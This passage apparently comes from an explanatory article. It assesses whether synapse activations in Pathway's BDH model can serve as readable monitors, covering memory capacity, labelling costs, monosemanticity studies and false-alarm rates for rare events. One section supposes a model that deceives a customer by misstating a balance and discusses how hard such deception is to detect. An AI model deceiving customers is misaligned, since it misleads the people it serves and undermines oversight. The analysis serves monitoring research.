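to keep the error proportional to √δ, where C limits how many earlier patterns are related to any given one. If δ is 0.1 and the unknown constants are all 1, the currency model can hold about 455 unrelated facts, or 45 if each is related to nine others. The largest model can hold about 7,600 or 760. A bank's correspondence is full of related facts, such as the balances of several accounts on several dates, so the lower figures may be the relevant ones.

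The proof also assumes that the model prepares its patterns well, using vectors with positive and negative entries, but BDH's activations are never negative. If 5% of neurons fire in each of two unrelated patterns, the patterns overlap by about 0.05 however many neurons the model has. With random stored vectors, 400 such memories would produce an error of 0.05 × √400 = 1, as strong as the memory being retrieved. Rotation and training can both reduce the overlap, but this rough calculation suggests that adding neurons will help much less if the share that fires stays the same. Kosowski and colleagues expect that synapses may change less often in larger systems, which would be consistent with a smaller share of neurons firing, but they report no measurements across model sizes.

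A crowded memory makes a synapse value misleading. The value can still correctly show that a contract mentioned dollars on page 1, even though by page 50 the model can no longer retrieve that fact cleanly. The employee would see a high value on the currency synapse and assume the model could still retrieve the contract's currency.

The closest published test of capacity is small. Engdahl and colleagues gave BDH-CQ puzzles that each defined a new set of colour replacements, such as red for blue and green for yellow. The system solved all 96 test cases, with up to eight replacements at once. CodeSOTA recommends measuring recall as the text gets longer, the facts interfere more and the memory decays. These measurements would show where a model of a given size begins to fail.

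### Naming more concepts

In a large labelling project, Transluce described about 459,000 neurons in a Llama model. The currency model has some 10,000 times as many synapses as that, and the 800-million-parameter model has nearly 5 million times as many. At a tenth of a cent per automatic label, labelling every synapse would cost about $5 million for the currency model and $2.2 billion for the larger model, not including the cost of checking the labels.

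Labelling neurons would take far less work than labelling synapses, and a program could combine two neuron labels into a provisional label for the synapse between them. A neuron for sums of money and a neuron for country names might together indicate a currency, but they could equally indicate foreign aid. Someone would therefore still have to test the combined labels, but only for synapses that turned out to matter.

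A monitor can also be useful when most synapses are unlabelled, if it shows how much of the memory's contribution comes from them. Suppose the stored memory contributes 0.8 to the margin between "urgent" and "routine", and the labelled synapses account for 0.2 of that. The employee's screen could show that three-quarters of the memory's contribution has no label, and she would then know not to rely on the currency synapse to explain the decision. Large positive and negative contributions can cancel, so the display should also add up their absolute values.

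Labels for single synapses work only if the model gives a concept a synapse of its own. A model might instead spread the concept over many synapses, each of which rises slightly more often when the concept is present. One can measure how well a synapse separates two groups of texts by the distance between their average values, in standard deviations. If the values in both groups follow normal curves with the same spread, a separation of D gives

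ranking accuracy = Φ(D / √2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve below z. The currency synapse's 94.7% corresponds to D = 2.29. A synapse with D = 0.2 ranks only 56% of pairs correctly, and nobody would give it a label. But the sum of k such synapses with independent errors has a separation of 0.2√k, so 131 of them would do as well as the currency synapse.

Their errors would probably not be independent, because synapses that share neurons grow together. If the errors had a correlation of just 0.1, the separation of the sum would be

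0.2 × √(k / (1 + 0.1(k − 1))),

which never exceeds 0.63 however many synapses one adds. That is a ranking accuracy of 67%. Better weights could help if some synapses were more informative than others, and finding those weights means training a probe. The concept might then be easy to detect, but no single synapse would be readable in the way Pathway describes.

Deception will probably be much harder to monitor than currency, because a short list of names nearly defines currency. A model deceives a customer if it internally represents the balance as £200 but writes £2,000 to mislead them. The same sentence could be an honest mistake, a quotation or part of a story. If a synapse's activity rises at words like "lie" and "fraud", it would rise when a customer complains about a dishonest builder and stay low when the model gives a polite but false reply.

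To find a deception synapse, researchers would need examples in which the model itself deceives someone and closely matched examples in which it doesn't. They could instruct a model to lie, but a synapse found this way might respond to the instruction rather than to the deception. They would also need a model that can deceive, which a 38-million-parameter model trained to translate parliamentary speeches probably can't. So researchers can test the concepts that matter most for safety only in models larger than the one Pathway has examined, which have many more synapses to search.

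### Whether readable models are weaker

A model that gives every concept its own neuron may represent fewer concepts. The earlier two-neuron model could represent three concepts only because they overlapped. If this loss grew with model size, companies would have an incentive to give up readability as their models became more capable.

Researchers disagree about whether models perform worse when more of their neurons are monosemantic, meaning that each responds to a single concept. *Learning from Emergence* (Wang, Di and colleagues, 2023) argues that large models perform better partly because they have fewer monosemantic neurons, and reports that suppressing these neurons during training improved results on language, image and physics tasks. *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (Yan, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) found that this conclusion did not hold when the model changed. When Yan and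 colleagues trained models on people's preferences between answers, more monosemantic models did better, and a training penalty on correlated features improved the results. However, they used low correlation as a stand-in for monosemanticity. Two neurons can be uncorrelated while each responds to several unrelated concepts, so the result is weaker evidence about monosemantic neurons than it first appears.

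In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic replaced a Transformer's activation function with one that favours a few strongly active neurons. The share of neurons that people could readily interpret rose from 35% to 60% with little or no loss of performance, although the increase was smaller in the largest models. But there were signs that the change had made some concepts easier to interpret by pushing others into weak activity, where they were even harder to interpret. A test of BDH that measures only strong synapses could miss the same effect.

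OpenAI has tried another way to build a readable model. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained Transformers in which almost all the weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is non-zero. They then removed as much of a model as they could while it still performed a chosen task, such as closing a quotation in Python code with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. This often left a small circuit with recognisable parts. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary Transformers with similar general performance.

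These circuits are better evidence about causes than the currency synapse because Gao and colleagues checked that the circuit was enough to perform the task and that the model failed without it. For a model of a given size, fewer non-zero weights made the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability.

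BDH has sparse activity but not sparse weights, and every neuron can influence every other through the 256 shared numbers. This means it takes much less compute to train than a weight-sparse Transformer, but its decisions are less likely to depend on circuits small enough to draw. Pathway didn't measure how the share of monosemantic synapses changes with model size or performance, so its results can't settle the dispute over whether interpretability reduces performance. If that share stayed high from 25 to 800 million parameters while BDH matched the performance of Transformers, it would be good evidence that a model can be interpretable without performing worse.

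### Rare events among many texts

Even with a correct label, a synapse may be a poor alarm. Suppose a company wants to find the 1 text in 1,000 that needs attention, and has a synapse that detects such texts as well as the currency synapse separated its two groups of sentences. With normal curves of equal spread, the separation is 2.29 standard deviations. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold has to be 2.33 standard deviations above the average for harmless texts. The share of important texts above it is

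1 − Φ(2.33 − 2.29) ≈ 48%.

Of 100,000 texts, 100 are important, and the alarm catches 48 of them. It also goes off for 999 (1%) of the other 99,900, so only 48 of its 1,047 alarms, or about 5%, are real.

| False-alarm rate | Important texts caught | False alarms per 100,000 texts | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 21 of 100 | 100 | 17% |
| 1% | 48 of 100 | 999 | 5% |
| 16% | 90 of 100 | about 15,800 | 0.6% |

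The same synapse would work well for sorting letters if half of them mentioned a currency. A threshold that falsely flags 1% of the other letters would still miss about half of the currency letters, but 98% of its alarms would be right. So a demonstration on equal numbers of currency and politics sentences makes an alarm look much more reliable than it would be for a rare event.

The real figures could differ considerably from these. If the true ranking accuracy were 90%, the alarm would catch 30% of important texts at the same false-alarm rate, and at 99% it would catch 83%. Even then, only 3% to 8% of alarms would be real. The curves may also not be normal, and the highest values among harmless texts matter most for an alarm. Pathway's 50 politics sentences are too few to measure those values. Even if none of the sentences had set off the alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be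 as high as 6%. Measuring a rate of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 10,000 harmless texts.

To catch 90% of important texts and have half of its alarms be real, a monitor would need a ranking accuracy of about 99.9%. The linear probe for harmful prompts came close to that in the Google DeepMind experiments. A synapse may be able to do as well, but the best evidence so far falls far short of that accuracy.

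Monitoring more concepts produces more false alarms. If the company watched 1,000 such synapses, each with a false-alarm rate of 1%, a harmless text would set off ten alarms on average. To keep false alarms to about 1% of texts overall, each synapse could set off an alarm for only 1 harmless text in 100,000, and would then catch only 2.4% of the texts it was meant to find. If some synapses rise together, fewer texts would set off false alarms, because those synapses' false alarms would tend to fall on the same texts. The company could also attach alarms to only a handful of its labels and use the rest only for investigating.

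A second check can make a weak alarm more reliable. Suppose a reviewer or another model correctly recognises 90% of the important texts it receives and wrongly accepts 1% of the harmless ones. Of the 1,047 alarms, it would pass on about 44 real ones and 10 false ones, so 81% of those passed on would be correct. This assumes that the second check makes different mistakes from the first, but it may well misclassify the same texts as the synapse. The second check also can't recover the 52 important texts that never set off the alarm.

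To investigate an alarm, the reviewer needs the activations behind it. For a million 1,000-character letters a day, saving every value of x and y in the currency model would take about 1.6 petabytes daily. Saving only the letters would take a gigabyte, and the company could rerun the model on those that set off an alarm. BDH-CQ gives some reason to think this would work, since repeated identical requests returned exactly the same answers for all 419 ARC-AGI-1 test inputs. But when Engdahl and colleagues renamed the ConceptARC tasks and batched them differently, the system's first answer stayed the same in only 442 of 480 cases. A company that wants to replay a decision should therefore save the whole request and its settings along with the letter.

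Heavy use also has an advantage, because an alarm that is unreliable for single texts can still reveal a change across many. With a million texts a day and 1 in 1,000 important, an alarm with a 1% false-alarm rate would go off about 10,470 times a day. If the share of important texts tripled, it would go off about 11,420 times. Chance alone would move the daily count by only about 100, so the company would notice the increase within a day, even though it couldn't tell which alarms were real. However, a rise in the false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.1% would look almost the same. A new type of harmless text or an update to the model could cause that rise, so the company would have to read a sample of the flagged texts before drawing any conclusion.
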